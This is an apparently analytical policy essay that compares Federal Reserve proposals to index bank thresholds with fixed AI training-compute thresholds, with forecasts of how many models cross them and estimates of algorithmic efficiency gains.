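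Barr objects to the factor of 1.2 because the Fed designed the two methods to measure systemic risk differently, so there is no reason to expect them to move together or to correct one when they diverge. Using the less strict score to recalibrate the stricter one also weakens the case for having both methods.

Barr has a good point about how the Fed reached the number. The yearly indexing compares banks with the American economy, but the one-off cut relies on method 1, which compares them with other banks. However, GDP grew faster than the scores diverged, so a more consistent method would have cut the coefficients further, which counts against Barr's conclusion.

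The choice of yardstick makes a large difference, as a comparison based on official GDP, price and bank data shows.

| Basis for the one-off cut | Divide coefficients by about |
|---|---|
| Gap between method 2 and method 1, 2019–2024 (the Fed's proposal) | 1.2 |
| Global total for bank size in dollars, 2012–13 to 2024 | 1.3 |
| Consumer prices, December 2015 to December 2024 | 1.3 |
| Nominal GDP, 2019–2024 | 1.4 |
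| Nominal GDP, 2012–13 to 2024 | 1.8 |

Depending on the factor, the bank with $3,000 billion in exposures would get anything from 111 points for size down to 74.

The base year matters much more for GDP than for the Fed's own comparison. The two scores moved in parallel before 2019, so the gap between them is about 20 points whether the comparison starts in 2014 or 2019. With GDP, an earlier start adds years of growth. The Fed's stated reason for the 2019 base is that the scores diverged from then on, though the Fed's choice could also be read as a compromise between correcting for all the growth since 2012–13 and making no correction. *Statement by Michelle W. Bowman* (Bowman, 2026), the written testimony for a House hearing on 4 June, does not mention the base year.

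In its proposal, the Fed also asked whether it should recalculate each coefficient from the latest global totals instead. This would account for the differences between indicators that worried the Fed in 2015. The total for size has grown by about 66% in euros since 2012–13, but by only 29% in dollars because the euro has weakened, so the size coefficient would fall to about 3.4. The total for over-the-counter derivatives has fallen in dollars, from about $860 trillion to $745 trillion, so that coefficient would rise by about 15%. A single factor of 1.2 is simpler, but it lowers both coefficients, treating the derivatives market as if it had grown.

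Barr separately objects to the Fed's proposed change to funding. In 2015 the Fed meant funding to account for 20% of method 2 scores, but it has accounted for about 30%. The Fed attributes this partly to limited data when it set the multiplier, and would now bring the share down to 20%. Barr concludes instead that banks depended on this funding more than the Fed had realised, and that the danger was greater than it had thought. The funding also grew from about 30% to 40% of the banks' risk-weighted assets between 2016 and 2024. Inflation and economic growth did not cause that increase, so the case for indexing does not justify offsetting it.

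### GDP or consumer prices

The Fed also asked for comments on an alternative that would adjust for inflation since 2015 instead of using the one-off cut and the GDP adjustment. It would measure inflation with CPI-W, an index of the prices that urban wage earners and clerical workers pay. Capital proposals that the Fed and two other agencies published at the same time would use the same index to adjust dollar thresholds every two years, so the alternative would give the capital rules a single method of indexing.

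Consumer prices rose by about a third between the end of 2015 and the end of 2024. The alternative would therefore start with a larger cut than the one the Fed prefers, but later cuts would be smaller, since prices normally rise more slowly than nominal GDP. If prices rise by 2.5% a year and nominal GDP by 5%, the score of a bank that grows as fast as nominal GDP would rise by about 2.4% a year on the indexed components.

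Waller objects that housing, transport and food make up about half of the price index, while it omits the investment goods and technology that banks help to finance. A price index also depends on choices about which items to include and how to weight them, whereas nominal GDP is a simple sum.

The more important difference is how much a bank can grow before its score rises. With a price index, any growth in real terms raises the score and so counts as added risk. Indexing to GDP lets a bank grow as fast as the economy with no change in its score. The Fed's view that systemic risk is relative supports indexing to GDP. A regulator who thought that a bank becomes harder to rescue as it grows in real terms, even in a richer country, would have reason to prefer a price index.

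The Fed could also index to GDP but cap the adjustment, for example at 2% a year. If nominal GDP grew by 5% a year, the score of a bank that kept pace with the economy would then rise by almost 3% a year on the indexed components, or about a third over ten years. The cap would limit how far high inflation could reduce requirements, but most of the drift that the Fed wants to stop would continue.

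### The dollar line for stricter supervision

American law uses fixed thresholds to decide which banks face stricter standards, much as the EU uses a compute threshold for AI models. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required the Fed to set stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, but allowed the Fed, in some circumstances, to apply such standards to companies with at least $100 billion.

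Growth explains only a small part of that change. If Congress had indexed the $50 billion line to nominal GDP in 2010, the line would have reached about $69 billion by 2018 and $97 billion by 2024. Congress raised it fivefold because it had decided that many banks above $50 billion did not need the stricter standards. Indexing could not have replaced that decision or prevented the argument about it.

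Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. That was well above the 2010 threshold, even if that threshold had been indexed, but below the 2018 one. The failure doesn't show where the threshold should have been, because the Fed already had the power to apply stricter standards to a bank of that size.

The Fed added more fixed thresholds in 2019, when it sorted large banks into four categories, and none of them rises automatically. For example, a bank enters the second category with $700 billion in assets or $75 billion in cross-border activity, and the third with $250 billion in assets or $75 billion in certain other kinds of business.

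In the June testimony, Bowman argued that small, low-risk banks which simply grow with the economy end up under rules meant for much larger ones. Bowman cited, as one example, the limits on lending to a bank's own insiders, which the Fed has not updated for several decades. Bowman said these limits now discourage local business leaders from joining community bank boards.

Bautzer (2026) reported in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* that banks hoped the agencies would link the triggers for tougher capital rules to economic growth. By October the Fed was planning to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to Berry (2026) in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*.

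In the testimony of 1 December, Bowman described a plan to adjust fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. EconoTimes reports that the plan would cover regulations that the Fed issues alone, some of which contain four-decade-old amounts. The $250 billion line is in an act of Congress, so the Fed could not index it this way alone. Regulators have also continued to make one-off changes. In September they raised the asset limit for banks that qualify for an inspection every 18 months from $3 billion to $6 billion, according to the Chinese newspaper 证券时报's *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”* (2026).

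A five-year interval is easier to administer than a yearly one, but it can pull banks into a class temporarily. Suppose a threshold starts at $100 billion, a bank has $90 billion in assets, and both the bank and the economy grow by 5% a year. The bank crosses the threshold in the third year. In the fifth, the Fed raises the threshold to about $128 billion, and the bank, now with $115 billion, drops out. With yearly adjustments, the bank would never have crossed it.

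If the Fed instead linked the threshold to consumer prices that rose by 2.5% a year, the threshold would reach only $113 billion in the fifth year, and the bank would stay in the class. The choice between prices and GDP would then matter more than how often the Fed adjusted the threshold.

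## How many models a fixed compute threshold captures each year

The training compute of frontier models, defined in this section as those trained with the most compute, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI (updated November 2026). At that rate it grows tenfold in about 17 months, whereas an economy whose nominal GDP grows by 5% a year takes 47 years to become ten times as large. The 20% gap that led the Federal Reserve to propose recalibrating its bank scores corresponds to about six weeks of growth in frontier training compute.

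### Thresholds in force and thresholds withdrawn

Lawmakers have mostly used two numbers, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

| Threshold | Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| 10^26 | New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
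| 10^26 | US executive order on AI, October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10^26 | US AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | Withdrawal announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply |

The AI Act does not explain why its threshold is 10^25 FLOP. When negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023, the Commission said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the largest Gemini model 5 × 10^25. Its list of models above the threshold includes two others from 2023, GPT-4 Turbo and Inflection-2, though Inflection-2 was almost exactly at the threshold. More than a dozen models on the list came out before the Act entered into force in August 2024.

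President Biden's executive order set the American threshold, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order gave no reasoning for the 10^26 threshold either. No publicly known model had reached it, and GPT-4 had used only about a fifth as much compute. The threshold therefore applied to future models, while the EU's covered existing ones from the start.

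In the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. A month earlier, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which used that threshold. The Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, used the same threshold to identify the models it would control.

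California kept the threshold of 10^26 operations when it passed SB 53 in September 2025, although developers had already reached it. The law counts compute from later fine-tuning and other retraining toward the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its first release. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's amended law takes a similar approach.

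### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts how many models will exceed these thresholds at the end of each year to 2028. The method starts with the total compute used for AI worldwide, takes the share used for training, and divides that share among models of different sizes.

Kumar and Manning had two conflicting estimates of the growth of total compute. Compute used to train the models in Epoch AI's database grew by a factor of 6.3 a year between 2017 and 2023, while a separate analysis of chip production and use gave a factor of 3.4 a year. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at 4.1.

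They then assume that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Developers use the rest to run models for customers and carry out experiments. The split is very uncertain. In another Epoch AI model that the paper cites, the training share was 90% in 2024.

The last step of the forecast extends a pattern in past data, on the assumption that it will continue. In 2023 the largest model, Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within a factor of ten of it accounted for 90% of the year's training compute, and models in the next factor-of-ten band for 8.6%. In other years, too, each band received roughly ten times as much compute as the one below it. A program sets a size for the year's largest run, adds randomly drawn models to each band until the band's compute is used up, and counts the models above each threshold. Kumar and Manning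 ran it 1,000 times and reported the median and the range that contained 90% of the results.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 (90% interval) | Increase in the median | Models above 10^26 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 22 | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 32 | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 40 | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 48 | 81 (45–148) |

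The counts are cumulative, and they grow by more each year because of how models are distributed across the compute bands. Each band gets about a tenth of the compute of the band above it, but its models are also about a tenth of the size, so every band contains roughly the same number of models. The median number of new models between 10^25 and 10^26 is about 15 a year from 2025 through 2028.

As the largest run grows, more bands lie above the fixed line. Growth of 4.1 times a year moves the largest run up by about 0.6 of a band, which adds about nine models to the yearly intake. The table shows increases of eight to ten. The total therefore accelerates without growing exponentially: it almost doubles in 2025 but rises by only 41% in 2028. (The number of models within a fixed distance of the largest run, by contrast, stays about the same.)

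The intervals are wide largely because the forecast usually assumes that the largest run uses anywhere from 5% to 50% of the year's training compute. GPT-3 accounted for 46% of recorded training compute in 2020, and Google's Minerva accounted for 15% in 2022.

As a rough calculation, suppose the largest run takes 16% of the total and the average model in the top band uses 40% as much as the largest. Each model then takes 6.4% of the total, so the band's 90% share is enough for about 14 models. If the largest run took 50%, the band would hold only four or five models, and if it took 5%, it would hold 45. The number of models a regulator must deal with therefore depends on how many companies can afford to train near the frontier, as well as on how fast the frontier moves.

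### How far to trust the forecast

Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. For the end of 2023, the median forecast was 22 models above 10^24, compared with an actual count of 19, and four above 10^25, which matched the actual count.

This test is weaker evidence that the forecast will hold than Kumar and Manning suggest, because they chose the method's settings using data for 2017 to 2023, which included the test years. Only one of those years tests the EU threshold, since no model exceeded 10^25 FLOP before 2023. The result for 2024 is more informative, because they did not use that year's data to fit the general pattern. The forecast was 23 models and Epoch AI's database had 24, although the forecast took the size of the year's largest training run from the same database.

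The database also leaves out models that are not "notable". Notable models are highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, historically important or the best at some task when they came out. Nearly every model close to the frontier meets at least one of these criteria, but many smaller ones do not. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them counted as notable.

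This makes the forecast less reliable for later years. The median forecast is three models above 10^28 by the end of 2028, which would put the EU's 10^25 threshold more than three orders of magnitude below the largest run. The threshold would then be nearly as far behind the frontier as 10^23 was in 2025. If the database misses models at the same rate, the true number above 10^25 in 2028 could be twice the median of 165, slightly above the top of the published interval.

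Epoch AI instead projects the size of the largest training run from investment, the price of computing power and the length of training, then estimates how many notable models developers will release and how their sizes will compare with the largest. It forecasts around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its low scenario and about 80 in its high one. The central figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24. By 2030 Epoch AI's median is 235 models, and its low and high scenarios give 61 and 528. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement does little to rule out errors in the data.

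### The count so far

Epoch AI's published list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and its *Data on AI Models* dates a count of "over 30" to June 2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are 23 models for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. The midpoint is 34, so the forecast was on track in mid-2025.

The count of 33 is uncertain because developers rarely publish their training compute. For many models, Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six of the 33 models are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, where a small error would put them below the threshold, and eight have no numerical estimate. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they were above it. The true count in mid-2025 could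 therefore have been below 30 or, at the extreme, as high as 55.

The list gives only a rough minimum for late 2026 because it omits a year and a half of new models. Developers announced about two models a month above the threshold in 2024. If they had merely kept up that pace, the count would now be close to 70, within the forecast's interval of 51 to 119 for the end of this year. This extrapolation is at least as uncertain as the list.

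According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American one. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with only about twice the EU threshold.

Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and larger runs may well have taken place since. If compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run would now use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 500 times the EU threshold. But the largest run need not follow the trend every year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies use much of their compute for experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a long, costly run. It adds that Grok 4 used more data in its initial training than any earlier model, yet was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

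### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI measured how much each source of growth in training compute has contributed at the frontier since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Approximate share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

Multiplying these rates together gives growth of about 3.6 times a year, while training compute measured directly in the same data grew 4.2 times a year. The figures differ because Epoch AI does not have all three quantities for every model.

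Of these sources of growth, longer training runs are the easiest to exhaust. Chips and training methods keep improving, so beyond a certain run length, a developer does better to start later with better ones. Epoch AI suggests that compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more chips. Without the contribution from longer runs, compute growth would fall from 4.2 times a year to about 2.7. The number of models that cross a fixed threshold each year would then rise by six or seven annually instead of nine.

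Chip supply also limits how fast frontier training compute can grow. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than this for a while if leading developers take a larger share of the chips or put more of their own chips into a single run. Epoch AI expects that they may have a much larger share of the world's AI compute within a few years, and their compute growth would then depend more directly on total chip production. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so a large acceleration would be hard to pay for.

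Kumar and Manning's forecast has a similar weakness. The lower of their two growth estimates assumes that the share of suitable chips used for AI rises by half every year. The share would then grow fivefold in four years, which is possible only if it starts at 20% or less.

Individual companies' spending also suggests that current growth rates cannot last. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to more than $2.5 trillion.

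However, the count would keep rising even if growth at the frontier slowed. If the largest run stayed at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the EU line would remain 1.7 orders of magnitude below it. At about 15 models per order of magnitude, developers would still release about 25 models above the line every year. The line would also become cheaper to cross. Training a model at the line cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025, and AI chip performance per dollar has been rising by 49% a year. At that rate, the chips for the same run would cost less than half as much after two years.

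### Models, providers and the AI Office

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five, which together make up more than half the list. The other nine developers have one or two each. There are fewer developers on the list than the 29 G-SIBs, but a developer has to evaluate each of its systemic-risk models, while a bank has one score and one surcharge.

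Some models on the list may have no regulated provider in the EU, because the AI Act applies to models on the EU market and developers may offer some Chinese models only in China. Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth when Epoch AI added it to the list. The list also includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, and Kumar and Manning note that it is unclear whether such models count as general-purpose. The cumulative forecasts do not subtract models that developers have withdrawn. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

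Other omissions make the list too short. Public counts miss models that a company uses only internally, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover some of these. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Few companies can currently afford that for a model above 10^25 FLOP, but the cost is falling.

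The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch AI counts versions built on the same large training run as one model because it expects EU regulators to do much the same, unless a version significantly changes the risk. Even so, its list has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which it believes were built on another frontier model. The legally relevant count will be the Commission's. Article 52 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current while protecting confidential business information.

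The AI Office's workload depends on both the number of providers and the number of models. A provider can write a single safety policy for the whole company, and officials who have studied it need not start again with the next model. But test results, security measures and incident reports concern particular models. In the forecast, the number of new models above 10^25 rises from 22 a year in 2025 to 48 in 2028, or almost one a week. The Office's work should grow more slowly than the number of models if most new models come from companies it already knows, and faster if cheaper training brings in many new providers.

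The Office has only just begun to enforce the rules. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October the Commission had drawn criticism for the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could respond to the growing number of captured models by expanding their capacity and lightening the duties for less risky models, or by taking some models out of scope. Lighter duties would help the Office only if it could identify the less risky models without fully reviewing every model.

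## Efficiency gains and whether a model's risk is absolute or relative

Models below a fixed threshold become more capable as developers improve their methods, but a count of the models above the threshold leaves them out. The speed of that improvement determines how capable a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is in a given year. Whether a regulator should correct for the improvement depends on whether a model is dangerous because of what it can do or because of how it ranks among other models. In this section, "the frontier" means the most capable models at a given date.

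### Measuring a gain in efficiency

Researchers usually express an improvement in algorithmic efficiency as a compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines this gain by comparing two training methods. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs only C/f, the gain is f. For example, if the old method needs 10^25 FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10^24, the gain is five.

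The simplest way to measure progress in efficiency is to pick a performance target and track the least compute needed to reach it each year. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years.

Such comparisons are harder for language models, because developers rarely train the same model again with different methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) instead used data from hundreds of existing models. It started with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of its training data. It added terms that let each parameter and each token count for more in later years, and fitted them to the data. The paper estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold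 between 2012 and 2023, and that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year.

This estimate is a residual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that extra inputs do not explain. A residual also includes the effects of other things that changed at the same time. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's (2025) argument that compute and measured efficiency rise together in the data, and that correcting for this may reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

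### Gains that depend on scale

The 22,000-fold estimate also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs in the same proportion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from test scores, makes the same assumption in its main model. In that model, capability is a straight line:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Better methods raise b, so the whole line moves up and the compute-equivalent gain is the same at every scale. If better methods make the line steeper instead, by raising k, the gain can be larger for bigger runs. Ho and colleagues considered a similar possibility but left it out of their main model because the effect appeared negligible in their data.

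Gundlach and colleagues tested it experimentally and reached a different conclusion. They trained small language models, with at most 29 million parameters, and removed improvements one at a time to see how much more compute the models needed. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. The combined gain includes the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. Even after allowing for better data and other changes the experiments did not cover, the gain at this scale was less than 100-fold.

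Much of the missing progress seems to come from the switch to Transformers, whose advantage grew with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a developer with only 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been just 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a similar period.

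The figure of 3,360 is an extrapolation far beyond the scale of the experiments, so a small error in the slopes would change it a lot. The conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust, since it still held when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction.

They also show that the rate of progress depends on the older method used for comparison. In one of their examples, a series of ever larger modern models gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers. A statement such as "efficiency doubles every year" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a baseline and an amount of compute.

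The efficiency gains that matter for a threshold are those at the threshold's own level of compute. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is now far below the compute used in the largest training runs. If the gains are concentrated in those runs, models just under the threshold have improved less than the headline estimates imply. If a regulator kept lowering the threshold to hold capability constant, each cut would also achieve less, because better methods would help less at smaller scales.

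### Estimates from 2026

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes how an AI company probably calculates its yearly efficiency gain. Suppose its best model took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the 2026 model would have taken 10^26 FLOP with 2025 methods. The gain is then about 3.3. But part of that gain exists only because the company also tripled its compute. To remove that part, the company can train a smaller model with 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP. If 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5.

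Davidson invented these numbers to illustrate that scale makes little difference over a single year, because compute does not grow much in that time. A regulator needs the second calculation, since it holds compute at the threshold. Companies could run it, but the public estimates come from outsiders with much smaller budgets.

Patel and Han (2026) ran one such experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined the publicly known methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold, and better designs and training methods raised it 3.7-fold. The two gains were nearly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues had put the gain from data at no more than threefold.

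Patel and Han give reasons to doubt that their split applies at the frontier. Small models benefit a lot from carefully chosen text, whereas large ones can absorb lower-quality text. New designs may also have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a measure of compute saved does not capture.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. For each level of capability on a set of benchmarks, the paper tracks the least training compute that any model had used to reach that level. An average over the levels, with subjective weights, gives a 60-fold fall each year, so the compute needed halves every two months. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter found the 16- to 26-fold rates at some levels more reasonable as falls in the compute needed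 to reach a benchmark score, but thought that even these overstated algorithmic progress.

The newest data concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this measure, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed it for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the factor ranges from four to ten,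 depending on how one fits the trend.

The data do not show how much of this comes from efficiency, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of research and a lot of unused compute at once. Anthropic's figures fit this fairly well. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. There is also some doubt about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's test sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact.

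Whatever the cause, progress at a leading company was nearly flat for years and then rapid, so an average over 2012 to 2023 is a poor guide to how much a threshold has shifted in any one year.

### Capability from outside pretraining

Developers improve a model further in post-training, the stage after pretraining. An important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software reinforces the behaviour that succeeds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training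 and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A legal measure of total training compute accounts for reinforcement learning if it includes post-training, but it still leaves out inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates a general acceleration in capability to the months when developers increased both reinforcement learning and inference compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by as much as ten times, though such models cost much more to run. On that estimate, a reasoning model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining could match a conventional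 model with 2 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

Loss can also change without a matching change in measured capability. Techkoll reports that two capability indices show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a longer answer, and that this skill raises benchmark scores separately from good pretraining.

Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and ability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model picks up some abilities that originally took far more compute to produce. Suppose the large model used 10^26 FLOP and the small one 5 × 10^24. A regulator that counts only the small model's own training run will place it below the EU threshold, although some of its abilities come from a run that used ten times the threshold.

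### More access and higher performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every developer gets better performance from its existing budget. In the paper's illustration, the developer with the most compute is the first to reach "Capability X". A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, when the leader is already well beyond it.

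To illustrate how long the delay might be with invented numbers, suppose Capability X takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, efficiency triples every year at all scales, and compute budgets stay the same. A developer with 5 × 10^25 FLOP reaches the capability in about eight months, and a developer with 5 × 10^24 FLOP reaches it in about two years and nine months. By then, the larger developer's training run yields as much as 10^27 FLOP would today.

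The time a developer needs to match a rival with ten times its budget depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. It is about three years if efficiency grows by a factor of 2.1 a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, and about seven months at MIRI's rate of 60. Growing budgets would shorten the wait for smaller developers. The wait would be longer if efficiency gains increased with scale, because new methods would then help the leader more.

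The access effect is therefore a reason to lower a threshold, while the performance effect is a reason to raise it as the leader advances, so no single number can serve both purposes for long.

### Dollars and FLOP

The bank thresholds that American regulators want to index have an obvious resemblance to the compute threshold, since time makes all of them obsolete. But inflation and efficiency change the meaning of a unit in opposite ways. When prices rise, a dollar measures less. When efficiency rises, a FLOP yields more. A regulator that wants its threshold to keep its meaning must therefore make opposite corrections:

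dollar threshold = old threshold × rise in prices

compute threshold = old threshold ÷ compute-equivalent gain

If training becomes three times as efficient, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to come down to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to cover models of the same capability. Inflation has the opposite effect on thresholds for banks, since a one-third rise in prices means a $50 billion threshold has to go up to about $67 billion to cover banks of the same real size.

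The table applies each estimate to the three years since negotiators agreed on the EU threshold.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Compute in December 2026 equal to 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.9 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The top three rows agree within a factor of about three and a half, which is closer than one might expect from such different methods. But they come from models smaller or older than those the EU threshold covers, so they are a rough guide at best. The figure in the MIRI row is about 1/2,000 of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a marker for general-purpose models of any kind. That is a good reason not to compound a rate of 60 over several years, but it doesn't show that the rate was wrong for the period it describes.

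By any of these estimates, the EU threshold now corresponds to considerably more capability than when negotiators chose it. Raising it in line with the growth of compute, as the Fed would raise its thresholds in line with the economy, would increase that capability further. A threshold that had quadrupled every year would now be 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If efficiency improved by a factor of 2.1 a year, a model just below that threshold would be as capable as one trained with 2023 methods and almost 300 times GPT-4's compute.

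Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether Waller's case for relative size carries over from banks to AI models. The argument works for banks because the economy that has to absorb a failure grows along with them. GPT-4 was among the largest models in the world in 2023, but its training compute is now ordinary, so it has fallen in rank like a bank that stays the same size while the economy grows. But suppose that a model of its size could give a novice working instructions for a dangerous pathogen. The existence of larger models would not make the pathogen less deadly or reduce the number of people it could infect. Waller's argument therefore does not apply to this kind of harm, because nothing grows along with the largest models to absorb it.

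A defender of relative thresholds could answer that one more model providing the instructions does little extra damage once a dozen others already do. This is true of the thirteenth model taken alone. But each of the other providers could make the same argument, and then none would have a reason to take precautions. The argument is also weaker if the other models refuse such requests and the new one does not.

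### Which risks are relative

How much a model helps with weapons and cyberattacks depends largely on its absolute capability. An attacker needs a model that is good enough for the task, whether or not a better one exists. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model well behind the frontier at the time, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. The risk of cyberattacks is also partly relative, because defenders can use stronger models to find the same flaws first, but this only helps if the fixes reach users in time.

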